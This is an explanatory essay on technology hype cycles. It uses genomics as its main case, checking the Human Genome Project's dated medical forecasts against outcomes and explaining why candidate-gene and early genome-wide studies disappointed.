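# Hype cycles in emerging technology, with genomics as the main case

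## What hype is, and what genomics set out to do

A hype cycle is a pattern in which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse, and then recover to a realistic level. Hype means claims about a technology's present state or future benefits that go beyond the evidence. Scholars have reported hype in stem cell research, nanotechnology, brain imaging, nutrition and artificial intelligence. It matters because it affects funding, careers and medical decisions. Genomics, the study of whole genomes together with the tests, drugs and companies that have grown out of it, is an unusually good case. In the 1990s its leaders put dates on many of their predictions, and enough time has passed to check them.

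Calling a claim hype does not by itself accuse anyone of lying. *Spinning the Genome* (Caulfield 2018) argues that much hype happens without intention or even conscious effort, as researchers, press officers and journalists respond to the ordinary pressures of their jobs. An error is a claim that proves wrong, though the evidence may well have supported it at the time. Optimism is a hopeful expectation, and it becomes hype only when the speaker presents it as better supported than it is. Fraud involves deliberate deception, such as invented data, and the law has its own tests for it. People at Theranos, the blood-testing firm, both exaggerated the promise of its device and fabricated claims about what it could already do. *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (Intemann 2022) treats the case as fraud because of the fabrication.

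Every forecast goes past the evidence in some sense, so Intemann, a philosopher, counts an exaggeration as hype only when it is inappropriate. That depends on judgments about what the audience most needs from the communication and how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of being wrong. A hopeful paragraph in a grant application may do no harm, because specialists will read it and can discount it, while the same paragraph in a newspaper misleads patients. Intemann also uses "hype" only for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated danger alarmism. Because the definition relies on judgment, two careful people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a statement was hype. It is easier to check what the evidence supported when the claim was made, and that is usually the better place to start.

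Hype can consist entirely of true statements. In June 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that Stanford researchers were "stunned" by a stem cell experiment that helped a stroke patient walk. The trial had eighteen patients and no comparison group, and was designed to test safety. The article included those limits, and the lead researcher warned against overselling the results, but he also described a 71-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again. Six of the eighteen patients had suffered serious adverse effects. Intemann objects that ordinary readers would come away believing the trial had shown far more than it could. Omission can also create hype. Caulfield and two colleagues examined 307 news articles about injections of platelet-rich plasma, a blood product popular with injured athletes, and found that only 11.7% described the treatment as experimental, which Caulfield considered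 the accurate description.

The best-known version of the hype cycle comes from Gartner, a research and advisory firm that sells its charts to companies deciding when to adopt new technology. It begins with an "innovation trigger", a possible breakthrough that brings publicity, often before any usable product exists. A few success stories, alongside many failures, then raise expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". When products fail to deliver, interest sinks into a "trough of disillusionment" and some producers go under. The survivors improve their products along a "slope of enlightenment", and mainstream buyers adopt the technology on the "plateau of productivity". Whether real technologies follow this path has to be tested against evidence. *What Is Your DNA Worth?*, a critical BuzzFeed News essay on genomics, instead describes hope, then hype, then disappointment, with no recovery.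 *How to spot hype in a scientific field*, a Science Media Centre Spain guide for journalists, says that fields that fade after years of promise more often than not yield modest advances in the end.

### Genomes, variants and two kinds of disease

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA. The human genome has about three billion chemical letters, of four types, and most cells hold two copies, one from each parent. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries instructions for making a protein or a set of proteins. The US government's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that humans have between 20,000 and 25,000 genes. Sequencing DNA means determining the exact order of its letters.

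A variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs. Any two people match at about 99.6% of their DNA letters. NHGRI's *Human Genomic Variation* reports that a typical person differs from the standard reference sequence by about five million single letters, 600,000 small insertions or deletions, and 25,000 larger changes. Most of these variants don't affect how the genome works. Medicine's task is to find the few that matter and measure the effect size of each, or how much it changes the risk of a disease.

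Changes in one gene are enough to cause a single-gene disease, such as sickle cell anaemia or cystic fibrosis, and these diseases pass through families in predictable patterns. Many of them are rare. Common diseases, such as diabetes, heart disease and most cancers, account for the majority of health problems in the United States. Many genes contribute to them, as do diet, habits and exposure to harmful substances.

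Researchers expected sequencing to help with both, in different ways. Until then, they had looked for the gene behind a single-gene disease either by guessing a likely gene from what they knew of the illness or by tracing the disease through large families to one region of a chromosome. Tracing could still leave them with a long stretch of unknown DNA to search. With a finished reference sequence, anyone can look up what lies in that region, which removes most of the work. Cheap sequencing later made a more direct approach possible. Doctors in Kansas City sequenced the genome of an infant dying of liver failure, found a rare mutation that he had inherited from both parents, worked out how to counter its effect on his immune system, and saved his life. The BuzzFeed News essay includes this case, although it is scornful of the field.

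For common disease the plan had more steps. In 1986 the biologist Renato Dulbecco proposed identifying all human genes. He recalled in Scientific American's *From Genome to Cancer* that one of his overriding goals was to find the genes involved in cancer and, through them, new therapies. Near the end of the public genome project, its director, Francis Collins, and the science writer Karin Jegalian described the general plan in *Genomics and the Future* (Collins and Jegalian, 1999). Researchers would first catalogue the common genetic variants, then study large groups of people to learn which variants went with which diseases. Doctors could use the results to predict a person's risk, and drug makers could design treatments for the molecules involved. Collins and Jegalian already expected many of the relevant genes to have only weak effects and to interact with diet, infection and conditions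 in the womb. Much of the medical programme depended on how weak those effects were, which nobody yet knew.

### The Human Genome Project

In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined how and why to map and sequence the human genome, and predicted that the work would have a major impact on health care and disease prevention. The Human Genome Project began two years later. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health paid for the American share, and a charity, the Wellcome Trust, led the British share. Twenty centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China did the sequencing. Congress heard at the outset that the project would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and end by late 2005.

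The project's formal goals were technical. Its planners wanted the human sequence, those of several other organisms for comparison (among them a bacterium, yeast, the fruit fly and the mouse), and faster, cheaper sequencing methods. Better health was a large part of the reason for these goals but was not one of them, so scientists could meet every goal without achieving the health benefits that helped justify the project.

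In 1998 the project gained a rival when Craig Venter, a biologist who thought the public effort slow and too expensive, founded the company that became Celera Genomics and announced that it would sequence the genome by 2001. According to NHGRI's timeline entry *1998*, the public teams built detailed maps first and then sequenced defined regions. Celera broke the whole genome into random fragments and used computers to put them in order. The Department of Energy's *Private Sector and HGP* adds that Celera relied partly on the public project's results to do so.

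The two sides also disagreed about who should have the data. Researchers in the public project had agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to release their sequence freely within 24 hours. Venter meant to sell access and file preliminary patents on more than 6,000 genes, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, an educational history. Within days of Celera's launch, the Wellcome Trust increased its funding so that the Sanger Centre, the main British sequencing laboratory, could aim for a third of the genome instead of a sixth. People still dispute whether the competition sped up the public project or it would have finished early anyway.

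With a presidential election approaching, the White House pressed the two sides to settle their differences, and on 26 June 2000 they jointly announced working drafts. The public draft covered 90% of the genome and had about 150,000 gaps. In April 2003 the public consortium declared the project complete, with fewer than 400 gaps and less than one error in 10,000 letters. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a later fact sheet, says that version covered 92% of the genome. The technology of the day could not reliably read the remaining stretches, many of them highly repetitive, and it took until March 2022 for a different consortium to fill them in.

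The consortium called a 92% sequence complete, but it disclosed the gaps, explained why they remained and noted that they appeared to hold very few genes. Readers could therefore judge how far to rely on the word "complete", although the claim may look like hype and the consortium gave prominence to a more flattering figure, 99% of the regions that contain genes.

NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) reported that the project had cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than originally estimated, and had finished more than two years early. The later fact sheet gives a rougher figure of about $3 billion, because the accounts of so many international funders are hard to combine. Either way, the project did what its managers had said it would. Over the same years, the number of known human disease genes rose from fewer than 100 to more than 1,400. Sequencing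 a single letter of DNA cost about $10 at the start and 10 to 20 cents by 2001. In 2003 NHGRI called for technology that could sequence anyone's genome for less than $1,000, and laboratories have since beaten that price.

Celera did less well as a seller of data. Venter stepped down as president in January 2002 as the company moved towards drug development, and Celera later left the sequence business. Collins, who was not a neutral party, said in The Scientist's *Dueling Databases* that it would be surprising if any company again planned to support itself through subscriptions to such basic data.

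### Valid tests and useful tests

Most patients encounter sequence data only through a test, if at all, and a test can be accurate in one sense but worthless in another. The laboratory must first read the DNA correctly, which specialists call analytic validity. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017), a report by a committee of American experts, distinguishes two further properties.

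Clinical validity is how well a test result indicates whether a person has or will get the disease. The test for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, is the clearest example of high validity. The disease's penetrance, the share of carriers who develop it, is complete, so a positive result is a very strong prediction, although the age at which symptoms begin varies greatly. Most genetic predictions are much weaker. Even for single-gene diseases, researchers often lack good figures for penetrance because they first find the variants in people who are already ill or in families with many affected members.

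Clinical utility is whether using the test makes patients better off. The committee's example is Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. An expert working group asked whether doctors should test people newly diagnosed with bowel cancer for it. No trial had followed patients from testing through to longer survival, so the group combined evidence for each step in between. Testing patients identifies families with the syndrome, their relatives then come forward for testing, those at risk attend recommended check-ups more consistently, and regular colonoscopy prevents cancers. The group judged this evidence adequate. The relatives are the ones who benefit, because the patient tested first already has cancer.

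A test's utility depends on what doctors and patients do with the result. The strongest evidence of utility comes from trials that randomly assign people to have the test or go without it. Researchers have run such trials for warfarin, a blood thinner, using two genes to help set the dose, but they are uncommon. The committee concluded that many genetic tests with established validity still had uncertain utility in many settings. Many disputes over genomic medicine come down to the difference between validity and utility. A variant may truly be more common in people with diabetes, yet a doctor may learn almost nothing from it about a particular patient.

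### Who hears the promises

Promises about genomics have been made to four audiences, each with something the field needs. The public and its funders provide tax money and political support. Caulfield points out that genomics needs large sums over long periods, and that scientists obtain them partly through enthusiasm and optimistic forecasts. Investors provide capital in the hope of a share of later profits. Customers provide revenue. Celera expected its customers to subscribe to its database, and the field's other customers have been hospitals, patients and healthy people curious about their own DNA. Prospective hires provide labour. Intemann notes that a new field has to draw in researchers willing to invest their time. Relying on a forecast is riskier for a doctoral student, who commits five years to one field, than for an investor, who can spread money over twenty companies.

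The audiences also differ in what they can check. A panel of geneticists reviewing a grant application knows roughly how far to discount the paragraph about cures. A patient reading a headline generally does not, and may badly want the claim to be true. Intemann sees this as a reason to hold claims made to the public to a stricter standard. An investor may understand a company's finances but not the biology. When the two drafts of the genome appeared in June 2000, taxpayers had reason to ask whether the medicine would follow, while Celera's shareholders had the narrower question of who would pay for a sequence that the public project was giving away.

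## What was predicted for genomic medicine, and what happened

In May 1999, thirteen months before the White House announcement, Collins used the Shattuck Lecture to the Massachusetts Medical Society to describe the kind of medicine he expected to follow. The published text, *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins 1999), describes a hypothetical patient called John who sees his doctor in 2010.

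John is 23, has high cholesterol and has smoked a pack a day for six years. His father died at 48, and heart attacks run on that side of the family. He agrees to fifteen genetic tests for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent and declines ten for illnesses they don't. He gets his results a week after a cheek swab. His lifetime risk is 7% for prostate cancer and 10% for Alzheimer's disease, both less than half the usual figure. His risk is 70% for coronary artery disease (two and a half times the usual figure), 23% for colon cancer (four times) and 40% for lung cancer (six times). A drug regimen matched to his genes brings his heart risk down to normal. He plans yearly colonoscopies from the age of 45, and because of his lung cancer risk he joins a support group and gives up smoking.

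John was hypothetical, as were three of the genes in his results. Elsewhere in the lecture, Collins was more cautious, saying that finding the many weak genes behind common diseases remained "a formidable task" and that new treatments would take many more years than new tests. He also discussed haemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body stores too much iron. It affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent. One mutation causes most cases, and regular removal of blood gives patients a normal lifespan, so the disease looked ideal for mass screening. But some people with the mutation never show any sign of illness, and Collins wanted more research before anyone tested whole populations. John's results included exact percentages and no such doubts, and critics went on to quote his story.

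### Speeches and dated forecasts

Politicians promised more. On 26 June 2000 Bill Clinton said that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". According to the White House transcript, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000), he expected doctors "in coming years" to be increasingly able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic roots. He thought it conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would know the word cancer only as the name of a constellation. Tony Blair ranked the achievement above the discovery of antibiotics. Venter noted that cancer killed about 2,000 Americans a day and saw "at least the potential" to reduce that number to zero within his audience's lifetimes. Words like "conceivable" and "potential" commit a speaker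 to very little, but few people watching probably remembered them.

At the White House, Collins said that the promise of the genome had come too late for his sister-in-law, who had died of breast cancer and whose funeral he had attended the day before. He gave no dates there, but he did in print. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, published in an American medical journal, Collins and McKusick (2001) wrote that genetic prediction of disease risk and drug response would become mainstream "in the next decade or so", with designer drugs soon after. In a version for general readers, *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian expected researchers to begin finding genes for some of the most common illnesses within five to seven years. They also thought it likely that by 2020 doctors would have a molecular "fingerprint"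 of every tumour and would choose treatment to match.

In his talks, Collins looked further ahead. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that follows genetics, reported from a conference in Lyon that he expected an average lifespan of 90 by 2030. In May 2003 he told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that "gene-based designer drugs" for diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and high blood pressure were likely by 2020, and that the care of mental illness would be transformed. He conceded in the same testimony, *The Future of Genomics* (Collins 2003), that prediction is "somewhat risky".

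At a meeting in 2000, he said that others might find his forecast for 2020 too conservative and that he hoped they were right, according to Kim Coghill of the trade newspaper BioWorld. At the same meeting William Haseltine, who ran the company Human Genome Sciences, warned that discoveries would be slow to reach medicine, saying "We know 1,000 causes, we maybe know 10 cures." Haseltine had a commercial interest in a rival approach, but his ratio was a better guide to the next twenty years than most of what the politicians had said.

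### Predictions and outcomes

The twenty-fifth anniversary of the drafts has prompted several assessments. In *The human genome, 25 years later* (2026), the Catalan newspaper Ara interviewed geneticists about what had changed. In People's Daily, Xie Xiaoliang, who develops sequencing methods and directs a laboratory in Beijing, compared the field then and now (*人类基因组序列草图发表25年 这本生命“天书”有什么奥妙*, 2026). Five years earlier, the biotechnology trade magazine GEN had asked specialists to assess Collins's predictions, which ran decade by decade to 2040. *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (Joyner and Paneth 2019), by a Mayo Clinic researcher and an epidemiologist, is the most hostile assessment and covers the 1999 lecture point by point. The verdicts below are based on the wording and date of each forecast.

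| Prediction | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene tests give an ordinary patient useful risk figures for common diseases (Shattuck Lecture, 1999) | 2010 | Companies were selling such tests by 2010, but many predicted poorly. In 2026 Gemma Marfany, a geneticist, told Ara that genome-based prevention was only beginning. | Failed |
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions (Collins, about 2000) | 2010 | Doctors use many, mostly for single-gene diseases and inherited cancers. | Met |
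| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine (Collins, about 2000) | 2010 | Testing has spread through many specialties, but in 2021 doctors still told researchers they were uneasy about interpreting it, according to GEN. | Partly met |
| A US ban on genetic discrimination (Collins, about 2000) | 2010 | Congress passed one, and it became law in May 2008. | Met |
| Gene therapy succeeds for a few conditions (Collins, about 2000) | 2010 | US regulators approved treatments for an inherited blindness in 2017 and for spinal muscular atrophy in 2019. | Met late |
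| Researchers begin to find genes for some of the most common illnesses (2001) | 2006 to 2008 | The first big success came in 2005. Hundreds of variants followed, most with weak effects. | Met |
| Drug-response testing is standard practice for many drugs (Collins, about 2000) | 2020 | A few hospitals test patients in advance. In 2021 the practice was still rare in the United States and elsewhere. | Partly met |
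| A molecular fingerprint of every tumour, with treatment to match (2001) | 2020 | Oncologists routinely choose drugs this way for some cancers, but lack matching drugs for many patients. | Partly met |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, Alzheimer's and high blood pressure; mental illness care transformed (2003) | 2020 | By 2019 genome studies had produced few drugs for common diseases. Dementia was still widespread in 2026. | Failed |
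| Sequencing a person's genome costs under $1,000 (Collins, about 2000) | 2030 | Illumina claimed this price in 2014. By 2026 a Chinese team had cut the cost to a few hundred yuan, according to People's Daily. | Met 16 years early |
| Average lifespan reaches 90 (Collins, 2001) | 2030 | Joyner and Paneth found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy by 2019. No large country is near 90. | Not yet due; very unlikely |
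| Cures for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer (Clinton, 2000); perhaps no cancer deaths (Venter, 2000) | "Coming years"; "our lifetimes" | Cancer was still a leading cause of death worldwide in 2026. | Failed so far |

Collins seriously underestimated how fast sequencing would advance. He soon abandoned his date of 2030 for the $1,000 genome. His 2003 essay for Global Agenda, a World Economic Forum magazine, gave NHGRI's target as the next decade. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, announced in January 2014 that it had reached that price. Biometric Update put the previous year's price at about $10,000. Illumina was advertising its own product, but the trend is beyond dispute. The Sanger Institute's *25 years since the completion of the human genome project* reports that the first draft took almost ten years and that one high-quality genome is now sequenced every 11.8 minutes.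 Collins's list also omitted gene editing, now one of biology's main tools.

The forecasts that came true early were about technology, while most of the failed ones concerned patient care. Engineers can work directly on lowering the cost of reading DNA. A new diabetes treatment requires people to find the right genes, understand what they do, design a drug, test it on patients for years and persuade doctors to prescribe it, and failure at any step can stop it. Collins and his co-authors expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to contribute to diabetes. Researchers have since found hundreds of variants, each with a small effect, so the problems began near the start of this process.

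GEN concluded that Collins's predictions had been fairly accurate overall. The makeup of its panel helps to explain this generous assessment, since four of the six specialists ran or had helped to found companies in the field they were assessing. The least favourable answers came from the other two, Laura Hercher of Sarah Lawrence College on genetics training and Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital on drug-response testing. Hercher said that doctors' training remained "well short of the goal" and cited a study in which a significant number of women had both breasts removed although their test had found only a variant of uncertain significance, one that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

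### How Collins scored himself

Collins had marked his own work eleven years before. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins 2010), written for the journal *Nature*, he reproduced six predictions for 2010 from an old slide:

- predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions
- ways to reduce the risk for several of them
- many primary-care providers beginning to practise genetic medicine
- wide availability of genetic testing of embryos before implantation, and fierce debate about its limits
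- a US ban on genetic discrimination
- continuing inequality of access, especially in poorer countries

Collins wrote that all six predictions had come true, "with some caveats". In *A genome story*, an essay for the same anniversary, he again reported that "essentially all" of what he had forecast about tests, risk reduction and embryo testing had come true.

The predictions on Collins's slide were largely right as worded, but the wording made them easy to fulfil. A test can be "available" without being useful, and Collins wrote in the same *Nature* article that many consumer genetic predictions had limited clinical validity and utility. Doctors could "begin" to practise genetic medicine without doing much of it. Unequal access is likely with any expensive new technology, so it is odd to count that prediction as a success.

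Collins would have scored worse if he had included other predictions he made in the same years. His essay in Global Agenda expected "validated" tests for as many as a dozen "common" conditions by 2010, which is a much harder target. John's visit to the doctor was also set in 2010, and no doctor that year could have given him those risk figures with any confidence. The six predictions also leave out gene therapy for a few conditions by 2010, which GEN counts among Collins's forecasts. Collins told *Nature*'s readers that he was quoting the slide verbatim, but two months later he showed science writers a different version in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (Collins 2010). That version replaced the ban on discrimination with "reasonably effective" federal solutions to discrimination and privacy.

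He may have used the list he already had, but the result depends on the list. The six slide predictions give a perfect score, John's case is a clear failure, and the White House speeches contain little that could be checked by a set date. A fair test would require choosing the list before the results were known, or counting every forecast.

Collins admitted in *Nature* that the effect on clinical medicine had so far been modest and that the project "has not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". He also recalled being somewhat embarrassed at the White House because no scientific paper yet supported the announcement. He cited what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. That may be true, but a forecaster can invoke it after any disappointment. Harold Varmus, who was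 about to become director of the National Cancer Institute, was blunter in 2010, calling genomics "a way to do science, not medicine", according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. By 2014 Venter had conceded to a reporter, in a story carried by the Lincoln Daily News, that everyone had hoped for faster progress.

### What genomics delivered

Rare disease is the clearest success. Two decades ago, many families spent years going from one hospital to another without learning what was wrong with their child. Ivo Gut, who directs Spain's national genome analysis centre, told Ara that sequencing now identifies the responsible gene in about half of cases. He gave the example of Imerslund-Gräsbeck syndrome, which affects about six children in a million. Mutations in either of two genes stop the child from absorbing vitamin B12. Once doctors know this, they can give a much higher dose, which sometimes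 brings a rapid and dramatic neurological recovery. According to People's Daily, a 2001 survey in *Nature* listed just over 900 genes linked to inherited disease. By 2026 the main international catalogue gave a molecular cause for more than 7,500 inherited conditions. The first figure counts genes and the second counts conditions, so they are not directly comparable, but the increase is very large.

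Joyner and Paneth accept that sequencing has improved the evaluation of many patients with rare diseases, but object that it has led to few interventions. They add that laboratories have often had to reclassify variants that they first thought harmful. Both points are fair, though a diagnosis at least lets a family stop searching for the cause and find out the risk to later children.

Prenatal screening has reached far more people, though Collins's six predictions included nothing like it. In 1997 Dennis Lo, a Hong Kong researcher, found that a pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of her fetus's DNA. Laboratories can sequence these to look for extra or missing chromosomes, which spares many women an invasive procedure that carries some risk. Xinhua's *Human Genome Project inspires new breakthroughs in biomedicine* (2026) reports that more than 100 million women have had the test.

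In cancer, doctors can now match some drugs to the mutations in a tumour. Collins's favourite example in the early 2000s was imatinib, then called STI-571, which blocks the abnormal protein that causes one form of leukaemia when parts of two chromosomes fuse. Patients were already taking it in trials when the drafts of the genome appeared, so it did not result from the finished genome. The same approach later produced drugs that relied more on sequencing. Crizotinib, a typical example, shrinks tumours in about three-quarters of lung cancer patients who have a particular gene fusion, but only about 5% of lung cancer patients have a tumour that responds. Researchers also learned that cancers of different organs can share a mutation, and Gut says that this has let doctors try a breast cancer drug on kidney tumours.

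The gains are harder to see across cancer patients as a whole. One randomised trial compared treatment chosen by tumour sequencing with conventional treatment and found no advantage for sequencing. Joyner and Paneth report similarly poor early results from a much larger American programme that had screened about 6,000 patients by late 2018. Both results count against the expectation that every cancer patient would soon benefit. Because both studies included patients with many kinds of cancer, they provide little evidence against drugs such as imatinib in the patients those drugs suit.

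Research got much faster, as the project's planners had predicted. Collins's laboratory and several others spent years looking for the cystic fibrosis gene before finding it in 1989, at an estimated cost of $50 million. By 2010, he estimated, a good graduate student with the right DNA samples could do it in a few days. Scientists could also search the whole genome instead of testing only the genes they already suspected. In 2005 such a search showed that a gene involved in inflammation, which nobody had suspected, strongly affects the risk of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

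Roderic Guigó, a Spanish member of the original project, said at an anniversary event in Madrid in 2026 that genomics had contributed crucially to biology and had an important effect on people's lives, but that the effect had not been "extraordinary as promised". Researchers who spoke to Tech Brew (2025) likewise thought some of the promises had taken longer than expected. Most people who assess the field at its anniversaries have spent their careers in it, and some have a commercial interest. Eric Green, who defended bold predictions to GEN as head of NHGRI, spoke at this year's Beijing symposium as chief medical officer of Illumina. These ties give them reason to praise the field, so Guigó's admission that it fell short of its promises is stronger evidence than the praise.

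### The case against, and a reply

Joyner and Paneth think that the promises of precision medicine rest on faulty assumptions, and that more time will not fix this. Precision medicine is the programme of using a patient's genome to predict, prevent and treat disease. Collins's lecture included a diagram of the steps from gene discovery to better health, and they argue that almost every step has failed for common diseases.

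Family history, neighbourhood, income or simple body measurements often predict disease as well as thousands of genetic variants do, and for coronary heart disease, gene scores add little to the ordinary risk calculators. For the blood thinner warfarin, a pooled analysis of trials found no benefit from choosing the dose by genotype. Meanwhile, a single pill combining aspirin, a statin and a blood pressure drug has worked in trials without being tailored to the patient. Genetics did lead to a new kind of cholesterol drug, the PCSK9 inhibitors, but the clue came from rare families whom doctors had noticed because of their illness, not from large studies of the general population.

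Their strongest argument concerns John. Nobody since 1999 had found a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six, while smoking multiplies it by twenty or more. If the risk from smoking had not persuaded John to quit, a smaller genetic risk seems unlikely to. A review of 18 studies found no support for the idea that telling people their genetic risk changes their behaviour.

Their broadest test is less fair. They found no effect of the Human Genome Project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health. That is evidence against Clinton's prediction and Collins's forecast of an average lifespan of 90. But better diagnosis of diseases that affect a few children in a million could not show up in a national average, even if it helped those children greatly.

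Joyner and Paneth also argue that genomics took money and attention from more urgent problems, such as obesity, mental illness, opioid addiction, pollution and preparation for the next influenza pandemic. They write that these have "taken a back seat" at the National Institutes of Health and many universities, but they do not estimate the loss. In *Fiscal Year 2004 Budget Request* (Collins 2003), Collins asked the Senate for $478 million for his institute, and total spending on genome research was higher because other institutes also funded it. The amount is large, but Joyner and Paneth give no reason to think that Congress or the universities would otherwise have spent the money on public health. Prevention may have lost far more to ordinary medical care, since 97% of health spending in the United States goes to treatment.

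That last figure comes from *Precision medicine* (Rosen and Zeger 2019), which the same journal published on the same day as a companion piece. Antony Rosen, a rheumatologist, and Scott Zeger, a biostatistician, both work at Johns Hopkins University. They never mention Joyner and Paneth, and they defend a different idea of precision medicine, in which doctors use modern measurement and analysis to improve each health decision and genes are only one of the things worth measuring. The aim is to divide patients with the same diagnosis into groups that share a cause and need the same treatment. Their example is scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin. Some patients develop cancer at about the same time, and they tend to have an immune reaction to one particular protein and tumours with mutations in the gene for it. This suggests that the cancer sets off the disease, at least in that group.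 Rosen and Zeger think this kind of knowledge could also save money, since Americans waste roughly $0.9 trillion a year on health care and about 40% of the waste comes from badly informed decisions or poor incentives.

Rosen and Zeger concede that too narrow a focus on genes and similar molecular data will not improve care. In a Johns Hopkins Medicine press release, *Johns Hopkins Experts Know What Will Make Precision Medicine Successful*, Rosen calls that focus "too narrow and misdirected". Joyner and Paneth had noticed some advocates widening the term, but they kept to the genome because the promises had been about the genome. A broader programme may well be better, but its success would not make the forecasts for the narrower one correct. Rosen and Zeger also begin with a forecast of their own, that American medicine is on the edge of dramatic change. They call this change inevitable but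 do not say when it will come.

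## Why the biology disappointed

The medical plan that Collins described depended on genes that change a person's risk of a common disease enough for a doctor to act on it. Researchers were looking for such genes long before anyone could scan a whole genome. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, papers in *Nature*, *JAMA* and other leading journals reported that single genes caused bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and alcoholism. Berkowitz (2020), in *Sequencing the Human Genome Was Supposed to Revolutionize Treatment of Disease*, recalls that these reports drew enormous press attention. Researchers soon retracted the findings or failed to replicate them, and the press took little notice.

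### Candidate genes

Through the 1990s and 2000s, researchers usually looked for the genes behind an illness by guessing. They picked a "candidate gene" whose known function seemed relevant, chose a variant in it, and compared how often the variant turned up in patients and in healthy people. A small laboratory could do this with a few hundred volunteers.

*A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) collected more than 600 reported links between common variants and diseases. Of the 166 that had been studied three or more times, only six held up consistently. Well over half of the other 160 had been found again at least once, which helps explain why people went on believing in them. Some were probably real but weak. Others were found again by chance, since if ten teams test a variant with no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets a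 positive result.

Depression research relied on this method for longer than most fields. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events led to depression more often in people with the "short" version of a variant in the serotonin transporter gene. The idea was plausible because many scientists thought serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, was involved in depression. By July 2018 other papers had cited the report more than 8,000 times. A 2014 review, *The Genetics of Major Depression*, counted almost 200 genes that researchers had tested for a link with depression, but few of the findings were robust.

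Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, then checked the best-known candidates together. They found 18 genes that had each been studied in at least ten papers on depression, and identified the most commonly used variant for 16 of them. They used data from 621,214 people and registered their main analysis plan in advance so that they could not pick favourable tests afterwards. They looked at eight measures of depression, such as lifetime diagnosis and current severity, and tested whether childhood abuse, adult trauma or poverty changed the effect of any variant.

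One of the 16 variants passed the lenient threshold on one measure, but its effect was so small that a study would need more than 100,000 people to detect it reliably. None of the variants' interactions with stress or poverty passed. The gene DRD2 was linked to depression in one of the two main datasets but not the other. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than the rest of the genome. By contrast, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66% in the same data.

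Supporters of candidate genes had already objected that large studies measure depression crudely, ignore people's circumstances and leave out the type of variant that Caspi had studied. Border and colleagues included both the circumstances and the variant. To address the complaint about crude measurement, they simulated a study in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports. Even then, they would almost certainly have detected any effect that a study of 1,000 people had an even chance of finding.

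The older studies failed because they were far too small. The strongest single variant in a depression study of 480,000 people raises the odds of the illness by 4.4%. Even at the ordinary standard of evidence, a p-value below 0.05, a study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Studies of genes and environment published between 2000 and 2009 had a median of 345 people, which gives about a 6% chance of detecting it. A gene that does nothing has a 5% chance of producing a positive result, so a positive result was almost no evidence of a real effect. Journals made the problem worse by favouring positive results. In the same set of studies, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, but only 27% of attempts to repeat them were.

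Border and colleagues say that the original genes were "defensible targets" given what people knew in the 1990s. The first studies were therefore mostly honest errors. The volume of work that followed is harder to defend, because critics had been explaining the problem since the 1990s and interest in these genes had still not declined by the 2019 paper. A 2026 review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, was still assessing studies of this kind, and warned that any one common variant is statistically unlikely to have a large and repeatable effect.

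### A million tests at once

With a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers don't have to guess in advance which genes affect a disease. They measure a very large number of genetic variants in people with and without the disease, then test whether each variant is more common in one group.

Testing so many variants produces many false hits. A p-value below 0.05 means that a variant with no effect would produce a result at least this strong less than 5% of the time, so with a million tests, about 50,000 variants with no effect would pass. The usual remedy, which *Using omics approaches to understand pulmonary diseases* describes, is to divide 0.05 by a million, giving a threshold of 5 in 100 million. This lowers the chance of even one false hit in the whole study to about 5%. It made GWAS results far more reliable than those of candidate-gene studies, but a weak effect can pass only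 if the study is enormous. Detecting the depression variant, which took 34,100 people at the old threshold, takes roughly 170,000 at the new one.

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which brought together more than 50 British research groups, ran the best-known early test of the method. For each of seven common diseases, including coronary artery disease and type 1 and type 2 diabetes, it compared 2,000 patients with the same 3,000 controls. The results appeared in June 2007. According to Sturdy (2025), in *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, the researchers found 24 places in the genome with strong statistical links to one of the diseases, and *Science* named genome-wide studies its breakthrough of the year. *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies* reports that other teams have since replicated most of the new links.

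The effects were small, however, and the consortium wrote in its own paper that they were probably overestimated and had "limited potential" for useful prediction, singly or in combination. The study was large enough to detect variants that raised the odds of disease by roughly 50% to 70%, but it missed many weaker ones.

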